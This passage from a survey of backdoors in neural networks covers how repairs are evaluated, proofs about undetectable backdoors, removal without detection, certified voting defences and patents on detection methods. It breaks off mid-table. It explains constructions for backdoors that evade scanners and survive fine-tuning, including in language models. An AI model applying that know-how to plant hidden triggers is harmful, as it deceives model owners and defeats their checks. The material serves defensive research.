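The drop in clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a repair may lower the accuracy of any network, backdoored or not. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues measure this effect with the nearly unpoisoned networks from their retest of fine-tuning. Each is the twin of a backdoored network, with the same settings, random seed and repair. The researchers call the twin's drop in accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts from the total.

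An invented example shows the calculation:

| Network | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.0% | 89.5% | 1.5 points |
| Clean twin | 93.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 point |

A paper would normally report that the repair lowers the backdoored network's score by 1.5 points, but the same repair lowers the score of its twin, a network without a backdoor, by 1.0 point. The other 0.5 points can't simply be attributed to removing the backdoor. The backdoored network started 2.0 points below its twin and finished 2.5 points below it, and the two networks' scores before and after repair don't show how much of the starting gap the repair should have closed. Xu and colleagues therefore report the twin's loss (the tare) and the final gap beside the backdoored network's loss, which they leave uncorrected.

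Plain fine-tuning barely lowers the accuracy of a clean twin, but some other repairs lower it more than they lower the backdoored network's. On CIFAR-10 networks with a patch trigger, I-BAU lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in the backdoored network and 5.7 in the twin, and SAU lowered it by 1.4 and 2.7. An owner who repaired a healthy model as a precaution could therefore lose more accuracy than the published results suggest. BackdoorBench's version of anti-backdoor learning ruined 41 of 50 clean twins, although the method's original paper reported a loss of less than one point on clean data.

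The choice of settings can also hide the harm a repair does. BackdoorBench uses the ASR on test images to choose the threshold for adversarial neuron pruning, but a defender without the trigger cannot measure that ASR. When the threshold was chosen without the ASR, the twin's loss rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

Xu and colleagues also read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench. Two of these papers claimed that a repair did not lower clean accuracy, but the claim depended on the benchmark's networks being undertrained. Both methods lowered the accuracy of properly trained twins. Comparing with a twin does not change which repair ranks highest against a given attack, since all the repairs start from the same network.

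### How rankings change with the test

Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence on four datasets and four network designs, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Most defences removed the patch trigger easily, but the blended trigger, from a 2017 attack, was still hard to remove on all four datasets. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

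A higher poisoning rate can make a repair either harder or easier. Defences that filter the training data usually left a higher attack success rate (ASR) as the poisoning rate rose, probably because they missed more poisoned images. With fine-tuning, fine-pruning, attention distillation and Neural Cleanse, the ASR after repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. For one clean-label attack, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before repair at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. At the higher rate, fine-tuning had more errors to correct and changed the neurons' activations more. A comparison at a single poisoning rate can therefore favour one kind of defence.

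How well a repair works also depends partly on the network's design. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence called Trap and Replace left an average ASR of about 7% in one convolutional network but 51% in a vision transformer, both trained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, I-BAU and attention distillation severely reduced clean accuracy in every design. Only Meta-Sift, which works on the data before training, kept accuracy between 66% and 80% with an ASR of at most 1%. The researchers used each method's default settings, so they probably underestimated several methods, but a defender who does not know the attack may have little basis for choosing other settings.

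Test results also depend partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Of the 183 papers on defences they reviewed, about 73% used handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, about 20% used ImageNet, and only about 5% reported running time.

### Attackers who know the defence

About 58% of the reviewed papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. These tests vary greatly in strength. *Lethe* (2025) repairs a language model by merging its weights with those of a clean model. The simulated attacker tried to cancel this in advance by subtracting a clean model's weights, but the repair still cut the ASR from 99.7% to 8.6%. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a repair that suppresses the parts of a language model that carry the backdoor's signal.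 Its simulated attacker amplified that signal beforehand. Amplifying it by 50% reduced clean accuracy to 48.3%, so the researchers used 20% instead, and the repair still worked.

Both attackers made only one fixed adjustment, whereas a determined attacker would try many. *GARD* (2026), a repair for models that link images and text, faced a harder test in which the attacker repeatedly applied a short version of the repair to a copy of the model during training and optimised the backdoor to survive it. The repair still worked, but the attacker simulated fewer steps than the full repair takes.

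An adaptive attack can also succeed by making the repair lower clean accuracy so much that few owners would accept it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues designed attacks on BI-BAU that make triggered images resemble the target class inside the network. The average ASR after relearning was only 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%.

In all these tests, the people who designed the defence also attacked it. They know the method best but have little reason to keep searching for an attack that defeats it.

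### What a sound evaluation should report

The guidelines that Abad and colleagues propose cover much of what a reader needs in order to judge a repair. The evidence on relapse and clean twins adds several items. An evaluation should report:

- the share of triggered inputs that get a correct or useful answer, as well as the ASR and clean accuracy
- the effect of the same repair on a clean model trained in the same way
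- the ASR after further training on a few triggered examples, with a clean model and a model repaired with the real trigger for comparison
- results for several kinds of trigger, including clean-label ones, and for several poisoning rates and network designs, with at least one large dataset
- the average and spread over repeated runs
- how the researchers chose the settings, whether that choice used the trigger, and whether competing methods got the same tuning effort
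- the running time and the amount of clean data required
- the result of an attack designed against this particular repair, including what the attacker knew and how many variations the researchers tried

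## What can be proved about detection and removal

Experiments can only show that a defence works against attacks somebody has tried, while a proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented. Researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, and that voting can limit the effect of poisoned data. Each proof depends on assumptions that large modern networks may not meet.

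### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

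In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a key, which the attacker can use to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives nearly the same results on both classifiers:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

A(h) = 1 means that test A flags classifier h. The security level depends on n, much as a password's security depends on its length, and negl(n) shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. An efficient scanner that flags 5% of honestly trained models will therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

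The black-box theorem covers any classifier, provided the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. The defender would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The theorem assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does.

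Seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that the gradient of every loss is zero, and gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged. The rewritten network is similar in size and has one extra layer. However, a defender who can read the weights may notice the backdoor's signature check.

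The white-box theorem applies even if the defender has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)))

The numbers g_i and b_i are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights w_i. The attacker trains honestly on clean data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden regularity. Someone who knows the regularity can shift an input so that all the cosines change sign, which reverses the answer. Any efficient method of detecting this regularity would solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, efficient methods such as spectral signatures must fail. The other kind of network has a single hidden layer of random units, and its proof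 relies on a different hardness assumption.

In the Fourier version, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone can work out the key by comparing one triggered input with the original. The researchers left open whether a backdoor can be both impossible to copy and undetectable to someone with the weights, and whether their white-box backdoors can be made to survive fine-tuning.

The white-box theorem doesn't cover modern networks, because all their layers are trained. Its proof compares the backdoored weights with a known random distribution, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. Other constructions cover a wider range of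 networks, including language models, by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as far from practical.

### Backdoors planted through data

The attackers in these proofs control the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection. Suppose m examples are enough to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with m examples of the same kind, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

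Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, which are rarely available before an attack. The proof does not cover attackers who use the secret to optimise the poisoned inputs.

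### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The defender applies the same procedure to every model without deciding whether it has a backdoor.

The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) explain the idea with a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. To check 37 + 45, a user can pick a random number such as 20, add it to 37 and subtract it from 45, and enter 57 + 25 instead. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common answer is probably correct, even if the calculator gets 37 + 45 itself wrong.

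The same idea works for a model that predicts a number when the true function is close to linear. To estimate the value at an input x*, the defender draws a random line through x* and picks two points on it. The points are related, but each one alone is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region of possible inputs. A model that is accurate on most inputs is therefore probably accurate at both points, so the defender can extend a straight line through its two outputs to x*. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 3 from x* and 11 at a distance of 5 in the same direction, the value at x* should be 1, regardless of the model's own output there. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

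The defender needs only query access to the model, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n. A few clean examples are enough to check that the model is accurate on average. The main assumption is that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region and the true function has the right structure.

For every input x*, including one the attacker chooses, the result is almost certain to be within δ of the answer a fixed clean function would give. But the procedure magnifies small errors, so with n input variables the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 variables, for example, an answer accurate to within 1 requires a model accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the procedure needs d + 1 points on the line, and the errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d.

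Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also treat functions of yes/no inputs, coded as +1 and −1. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) Π_(i∈S) x_i

Here S is a set of inputs, and the coefficient f̂(S) measures how much their product matters. The method works if every nonzero coefficient of the true function is at least τ in size, which holds for shallow decision trees and for functions that depend on only a few inputs. A sufficiently accurate model has nearly the same coefficients as the true function, so the attacker can't hide an important product or give a large coefficient to an irrelevant one. The defender queries the model to find the important products, then estimates their coefficients from clean examples. This produces a new model whose distribution is almost independent of the attacker's choices.

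This theorem also requires very high accuracy. For decision trees six levels deep over 64 yes/no features, it covers only models that are wrong on at most about one input in 147,000.

None of this contradicts the impossibility result. The removal procedure's output is essentially the same for honest and backdoored models, so it can't be used to detect whether the original model had a backdoor. Removal also requires the true function to have a structure the defender can exploit, whereas the impossibility result holds whatever that function is.

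Without such structure, removal may be no easier than training a new model. Suppose the suspect model is perfect, so querying it is the same as querying the true function. A known theorem shows that, for data in general, such queries make learning no easier than random labelled examples do, apart from constant factors.

A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common or average answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a version of it blocks backdoors that make only small changes to the input compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers throughout the area around a chosen input. The random-line method is harder to defeat this way because it spreads its queries over the whole region.

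### A trigger as an ordinary feature

Detection can also be ambiguous for reasons unrelated to cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. An honest collection of photographs could also include cats in hats. Even the unaltered dataset produces a natural Trojan, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on that dataset classify the picture as "tennis ball".

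Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger cannot be distinguished from other features. They support this with examples rather than a formal theorem, but the examples show why each defence has to rely on an assumption, such as separable features for spectral signatures or a small trigger for Neural Cleanse.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average score on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it. The feature's strength at k is

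s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful attack needs a low g without poison and a high g with it, so s must be large somewhere in between. The method assumes that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature, because any stronger feature would make a better trigger. Under this assumption, the strongest feature provably identifies exactly the poisoned examples if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example well enough. Finding the exact solution takes too long, so in practice the method uses an approximate search that the proof does not cover.

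They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76% before the defense. Removing the highest-scoring images and retraining raised it to at least 83%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. But estimating the strengths required training 100,000 networks per experiment. In one experiment, the assumption failed at first because there were so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. Training on smaller subsets solved this, but they found the problem by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned.

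### Certified defence by voting

A certified defence guarantees that a limited amount of poison cannot change a particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides this guarantee with the same arrangement as SISA, in which models trained on separate parts of the data (shards) vote on every input. This guarantee does not require the defender to know which examples are poisoned.

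A fixed formula assigns each example to a shard using only the example's own content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one shard, and at most one vote. Suppose that class c wins with n_c votes and the runner-up has n_r. After ρ additions or removals, the winner still has at least n_c − ρ votes and the runner-up has at most n_r + ρ. The winner is certain to stay ahead if

n_c − ρ > n_r + ρ, or ρ < (n_c − n_r)/2

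If the vote is 70 to 30, the prediction is guaranteed to withstand up to 19 added or removed training examples. Each can change at most one vote, so the winning class would still lead by at least 51 to 49. Twenty could produce a tie, which Levine and Feizi break in favour of the lower-numbered class. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different shard, so the guarantee covers only nine altered examples.

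The defender can calculate this guarantee from models that may already be poisoned, because undoing up to 19 changes by the attacker could not overturn the vote either. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors. This is true only if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

Accuracy falls because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

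| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Nine changes are less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Ordinary networks often exceed 90% accuracy on this dataset. More shards allow a larger winning margin in principle, but they make the individual models so inaccurate that the actual margins shrink.

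Splitting the training data into shards reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all the images and use only its own shard's labels. With 1,000 shards, this version had 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It does not protect against an attacker who pastes a trigger onto the images.

A better way of combining the models might not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting over shards comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the individual models are trained with the most data-efficient method possible. Khaddaj and colleagues note that real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples, which makes small shards especially harmful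 to accuracy.

### Large trained networks

A customer who can only query a large classifier cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, since the black-box theorem covers models of any size. For someone who has the weights, the question is open, because nobody has proved either that a practical backdoor in a large trained network can be undetectable or that some scanner would always find one. When current scanners miss a backdoor, that is not evidence of cryptographic hiding, because simpler causes can explain the miss.

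The removal theorems do not yet apply to large networks either. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has the kind of structure that makes the calculator trick work. Without such structure, a defender has no known way to replace a suspicious prompt with random prompts whose answers determine the right response.

Voting over shards would work for a large classifier, but training would take a lot of compute and each model would see much less of the data. Guaranteeing one prediction against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed, and each would be trained on about 1/500 of the text. The method also requires a fixed list of classes to vote on, which open-ended text does not have.

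Another option is to require the company that trains a model to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Someone trustworthy would have to supply or verify the random numbers, because the white-box attack changes only those. Such proofs still require too much computation for large models, and they cannot stop data poisoning, because a company can follow the procedure exactly on data that an attacker has already altered.

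## How the techniques are claimed in patents

IBM has patented activation clustering and a way to repair a network by moving its weights along a trained curve. David Miller and George Kesidis of Pennsylvania State University have patented a form of trigger reconstruction through the company Anomalee. Patents show who sought to control a technique and from what date, but they are weak evidence that it is used or works well. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. The owner doesn't have to use it, and examiners don't test its performance.

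### Applications, grants and claims

An inventor or company files an application with a patent office. The US office publishes most applications 18 months after the earliest filing date. An examiner compares the application with earlier publications, called prior art, and rejects it or grants a patent, often after the applicant has changed the wording. A published application therefore shows only what the applicant asked for. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing if the owner pays the fees.

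A patent's description explains the invention, usually with many optional versions called embodiments, and its claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim refers to another claim and adds a condition, so it covers less. Someone infringes a method claim only by carrying out every step in it, so a claim with few conditions usually covers more than one with many. Applicants add dependent claims partly as a fallback in case a court cancels the broader claim.

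Applicants can describe and claim versions of a technique that nobody has built. The US Patent and Trademark Office rarely asks for a working model and doesn't require the kind of experiments that a scientific journal would expect.

### IBM's patent on activation clustering

US patent 11,188,789, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), claims the method of looking for clusters of poisoned examples in a network's activations. Its three independent claims cover the same steps, one as a method, one as a computer system and one as a program. The table compares claim 1 with the algorithm in the paper by Chen and colleagues.

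| Step in the paper | Claim 1 | Dependent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network on the untrusted data | Start with a training set and a network trained on it | Carrying out the training (claim 2) |
| Record the activations of the last hidden layer | Record the activations of any part of the network | The last hidden layer (claim 5) |
| Group the activations by label | Group them by the label the network assigns | Dividing the activations into segments by label (claim 8) |
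| Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers | Not required | None |
| Split each group in two with k-means | Cluster each group by any method | Two clusters (claim 9) |
| Judge whether either cluster is poisoned | Detect poisoned examples from the clustering in any way | The smaller of two clusters is poisoned (claim 10); every cluster except the largest is poisoned (claim 13); a person judges the average of each cluster (claim 14) |

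Claim 1 is much broader than the algorithm. It doesn't mention k-means, so its wording might also cover Guo and colleagues' detector, which clusters activations with DBSCAN. It probably doesn't cover the spectral signatures method, which scores each example without clustering, though only a court could settle either question.

Claim 10 shows that a patent claim can reveal little about a method's accuracy. K-means splits even a clean class in two, so the rule in claim 10 would label clean examples as poisoned in every clean class. The description recommends the rule only for training sets that the defender already knows are poisoned, but claim 10 omits that condition.

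The description also includes a backdoor removal system that none of the 20 claims covers. It works in four steps:

1. Give each detected example a correct label, which a person can supply.
2. Split these examples into a training set and a test set, for instance 80% and 20%.
3. Continue training the network on the training set.
4. Measure the error rate on the test set, and repeat the training if the rate is too high.

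If the error rate is low enough, the system classifies the network as free of the backdoor. The relapses that later researchers measured show that this conclusion is unsafe, because the test uses only the poisoned examples that the detector found and checks only whether the network labels them correctly. Someone who copied the removal steps but found the poison without clustering activations would not infringe these claims.

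### Filing first, publishing later

IBM filed the application on 7 August 2018. That same month, IBM Research announced an open-source version of the defence at the Black Hat USA security conference, in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. The paper appeared online on 9 November. The US patent office published the application, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in February 2020 and granted the patent on 30 November 2021. Claim 1 did not change between publication and grant.

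IBM kept the option of seeking patents abroad by filing before the conference. Many countries refuse a patent if the inventor made the invention public before filing, while US law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file. The patent's list of references includes the paper and Tran and colleagues' work on spectral signatures, but both date from November 2018, after the filing, so neither counts as prior art.

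The US patent office added 786 days to the patent's term to make up for delays in examination. If the fees are paid, the patent could last until October 2040. The code is public, but an open-source licence covers only the code released under it. Someone who writes a new program for the same method may still need the patent owner's permission.

The software release is better evidence of practice than the patent because it shows that IBM built the detector and let others try it. It doesn't show that IBM used the detector on its own commercial models.

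### Follow-up patents on judging clusters

Claim 1 of the original patent does not specify how to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. IBM later filed separate applications for several ways of doing so. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification* (Angel, Chen and Ludwig, 2021) claims the test that Chen and colleagues had found most reliable, in which a second network is trained without the suspect cluster and then relabels the cluster's examples.

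IBM filed this application on 16 September 2019, ten months after the paper described the test. That was within the US grace period, but the paper could have blocked a patent in a country without one. The US office published the application as US 2021/0081718 in March 2021 and granted it as US 11,538,236 on 27 December 2022, according to *Nathalie Baracaldo Angel*, Patent Leaderboard's directory page for one of the inventors.

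The published claims are less clear than the paper. The paper's test compares the number of removed examples that get their training-set label with the number that get the most common other label. Claim 5 of the application instead uses the "quantity of data points classified by the trained second neural model" as the first number. Read literally, that is every example in the cluster, which could never be smaller than the number with any particular label. Claim 6 treats a cluster as poisonous only if the first number is smaller, so the literal version would never find any poison. A programmer would need the paper, or a sensible guess, to implement the test correctly.

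*Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* (2022) claims a cheaper test that does not need a second network. This is US 11,487,963, apparently the granted form of US 2021/0081708. Suppose that cluster C has the label *a*, and let med stand for the median of a group of activations. The system compares two distances:

d₁ = distance from med(C) to med(a) and d₂ = distance from med(C) to med(b)

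where *b* is another label. Under claim 2, the cluster is poisoned if d₂ ≤ d₁. For example, a cluster of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" might lie at a distance of 4 from the median of all the speed-limit activations and 3 from the median of the stop-sign ones. The system would flag it because the examples look more like stop signs to the network.

The test depends on the poisoned examples keeping enough of their original features. If the network responds so strongly to the sticker that the stop signs end up closer to the speed-limit signs, the test will miss them. Like exclusionary reclassification, it would also tend to miss clean-label poison.

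Claim 1 of this patent includes a component that selectively remediates the poisoned clusters, and claim 3 specifies repairing or removing them. IBM's original patent did not claim a response to the poison. The extra step narrows claim 1, because a company that only detected poisoned clusters would not be carrying out every part of it.

Related patents cover other detection methods. *Automatically Determining Poisonous Attacks*, published as an application in March 2021 and since granted, combines several analyses of the clusters into one decision. *Using Gradients to Detect Backdoors in Neural Networks*, published in October 2019 and also granted, calculates how strongly each part of an input affects the network's output and searches those gradients for a pattern that might be a trigger. Four inventors of the activation clustering patent also worked on *Adversarial interpolation backdoor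 detection*, US 12,019,747, granted on 25 June 2024 according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024*.

### A repair claim without a backdoor

Zhao, Chen and colleagues repaired networks by training a curve between two sets of weights and choosing a point on it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects in Machine Learning Systems* (Chen, Das and colleagues, 2021) is IBM's patent application for the technique. (This is Pin-Yu Chen, not Bryant Chen, who worked on activation clustering.) IBM made a preliminary filing on 24 September 2019 and filed the full application in December. It also filed an international application, which can lead to patents in other countries. The US patent office published the US application as US 2021/0089941 and granted the patent as US 11,568,282 on 31 January 2023.

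Claim 1 of IBM's patent *Mitigating adversarial effects in machine learning systems* changed between publication and grant. The published version covered training a path between two models with "clean training data" and using it to generate a "sanitized ML model". The granted version calls the data "a first set of training data" and the result "a third ML model", and it also requires the system to receive the second model as a separate step. Neither version of claim 1 mentions a trigger or a backdoor. A poisoned first model and a trigger appear only in dependent claims, such as claim 2.

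The granted claim 1 could therefore cover someone who trains a path between two healthy networks for an unrelated reason, such as improving accuracy. That breadth may also make the claim easier to challenge. The patent's references include a 2018 paper by Garipov and colleagues on mode connectivity and fast ensembling (combining several networks' predictions). A challenger could argue that researchers were already training such paths and using the networks along them. The examiner had this reference and granted the claim anyway, but a court could disagree.

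Claim 3 adds a rule for choosing the point. The defender sets an acceptable accuracy and takes the point farthest from the suspect model that still meets it. Suppose that the required accuracy is 85%, and that accuracy along an invented path is as follows:

| Position t on the path | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 85% | 84% | 85% | 87% | 90% |

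A defender who starts at the suspect model and stops before accuracy falls below 85% will choose t = 0.4. But the farthest point along the path with at least 85% accuracy is t = 1, the second model itself, which may also have a backdoor. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, as in claim 5, the rule would select the result of fine-tuning. The method in the description avoids this problem by moving from the ends towards the middle and preferring points far from both models, but claim 3 includes only the distance from the first.

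The description also covers defenders with too little clean data to measure accuracy. They can repair other networks with known triggers, record how the results change along each path, and use the average to predict which point on a new path will be safe. This is risky because an average over known attacks can hide an attack that survives the repair much better than the rest, as a blended trigger did in Li and colleagues' tests.

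The description reads like advertising in places. IBM writes that the technique lets people use pre-trained models "without fear", but in the paper's experiments a backdoor could still partly work when clean data was scarce. IBM also describes fine-tuning as generally too weak to remove a backdoor, although fine-tuning was enough in the paper's example with a single suspect model.

### Anomalee and trigger reconstruction

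Anomalee's patents cover detection after training, when the defender has the model and some clean examples but not the training data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, August 2019) addressed the same problem. Miller and Kesidis had first filed for a patent on 29 May.

The published claim 1 of *Post-Training Detection and Identification of Backdoor-Poisoning Attacks* (Miller and Kesidis, 2021) covers a broad method in which the defender searches for changes to clean examples that alter the model's output, compares the changes by size or effect, and uses the best candidate to decide whether the model has a backdoor. In claim 4, the defender treats the model as poisoned if that candidate is smaller than most of the others by a chosen margin.

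This is close to Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues presented at a conference earlier in May 2019. One difference is that Miller and Kesidis's description includes a search for every pair of source and target classes. A network that recognises 43 traffic signs has 43 × 42 = 1,806 such pairs, but only 43 possible targets. Searching every pair can find triggers that work on only one source class, but claim 1 does not require it. The patent office granted a patent with the same title in 2023, and the examiner may have required narrower claims than the published ones.

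The dependent claims extend the method to many uses. Claim 8 applies the changes to neurons inside the network instead of to the input, so the defender does not have to know how the attacker inserts the trigger. Claim 13 covers face, fingerprint and iris images in access-control systems. Claims 16 to 18 cover models that predict a number, including the price of a financial instrument. These claims show where Miller and Kesidis thought the method could be valuable, but they do not show that anyone has used it there.

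The 2021 application builds on three earlier ones. Under US law, each claim gets the date of the earliest application that adequately describes it, so some of the 2021 application's claims may have a later priority date than May 2019. The difference could decide a dispute with someone who published a similar method in the meantime.

Anomalee has continued to file patent applications. TREA's directory page *George Kesidis* lists two titled *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, so the company is now also seeking to patent methods for repairing models. Neither is among the granted patents on Patent Leaderboard's page *George Kesidis*. The table gives the status of the main US filings.

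| Number | Owner | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,188,789 | IBM | Activation clustering | Granted 30 November 2021 |
| 11,487,963 | IBM | Judging clusters by their medians | Granted 1 November 2022 |
| 11,538,236 | IBM | Exclusionary reclassification | Granted 27 December 2022 |
| 11,568,282 | IBM | Repair by mode connectivity | Granted 31 January 2023 |
| 11,514,297 | Anomalee | Detecting imperceptible triggers | Granted 29 November 2022 |
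| 11,609,990 | Anomalee | Detecting imperceptible triggers | Granted 21 March 2023 |
| 11,704,409 | Anomalee | Detecting backdoors after training | Granted 18 July 2023 |
| 2024/0144097 | Anomalee | Detection and mitigation | Application published 2 May 2024 |
| 2025/0029013 | Anomalee | Detection and mitigation | Application published 23 January 2025 |

IBM's activation clustering claims require a classifier with labels, so they would not cover a search through a language model's ordinary pretraining text. The mode connectivity claim covers any machine learning model, but only if someone trains a path between two models. Averaging the weights of several language models, as Arora and colleagues did, does not involve training a path.

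### Can anyone patent a training method?

US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematics on its own. This is a problem for machine learning patents, since training a network and clustering its activations are calculations. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), an examiner first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the claim must add more than an instruction to carry out the idea on an ordinary computer.

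In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to qualify for a patent.

*Ex parte Desjardins* reached the opposite result. It concerned a Google DeepMind application for training one model on several tasks in turn without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. The patent office's appeal board had rejected the claims as an abstract idea. In September 2025, a review panel that included the office's director overturned that rejection because the training method improved how the model itself worked. The panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, so the applicant had not yet won a patent. The office later made the decision precedential, so its own judges must follow it, but courts need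 not.

The invention in *Desjardins* prevents the catastrophic forgetting that Zhu, Hu and colleagues want to cause in a backdoored network. An applicant could defend a claim to their kind of repair with a similar argument, since the method produces a model that works better in a specific way. A claim that ends with a list of suspicious training examples seems easier to challenge, because it leaves the model unchanged. The patent office granted a claim of this kind to IBM in 2021, for activation clustering, but a court could still find that it covers only an abstract idea.

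### Reading a patent beside a paper

Patents usually contain much less experimental evidence than papers. The activation clustering patent gives its results for traffic signs in one sentence: the system identified all the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate ones. The paper, published three months after the filing, reports 100% accuracy for them. The patent gives no poisoning rate or number of images, so a reader can't tell what changed. It also leaves out the experiment on film reviews.

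Statements about rival methods can also stay in a patent long after they are out of date. According to the same description, a defender who retrains a network may need more than 10,000 clean images of handwritten digits to reduce a backdoor's success rate below 10%. By the time the patent was granted, Wu and Wang had used 500 clean images to repair networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 dataset. Applicants have little reason to update such comparisons, and the US patent office doesn't allow them to add new technical material to an application after filing.

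Limitations also get less space in patents. IBM Research warned in the blog post about its software that attackers who know about a defence can often bypass it, and called this a key problem for future work. The patent on the same defence does not discuss such attackers.

A patent and a paper on the same technique can also name different people. The activation clustering patent omits two of the paper's authors, Baracaldo and Srivastava, and names Jialong Zhang, who is not an author of the paper. Under US law, an inventor must have helped to conceive something in the claims, so running the experiments or writing the paper is not enough.

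Searching for patents is harder because their vocabulary differs from that of research papers:

| Usual term in research | Wording in patents |
|---|---|
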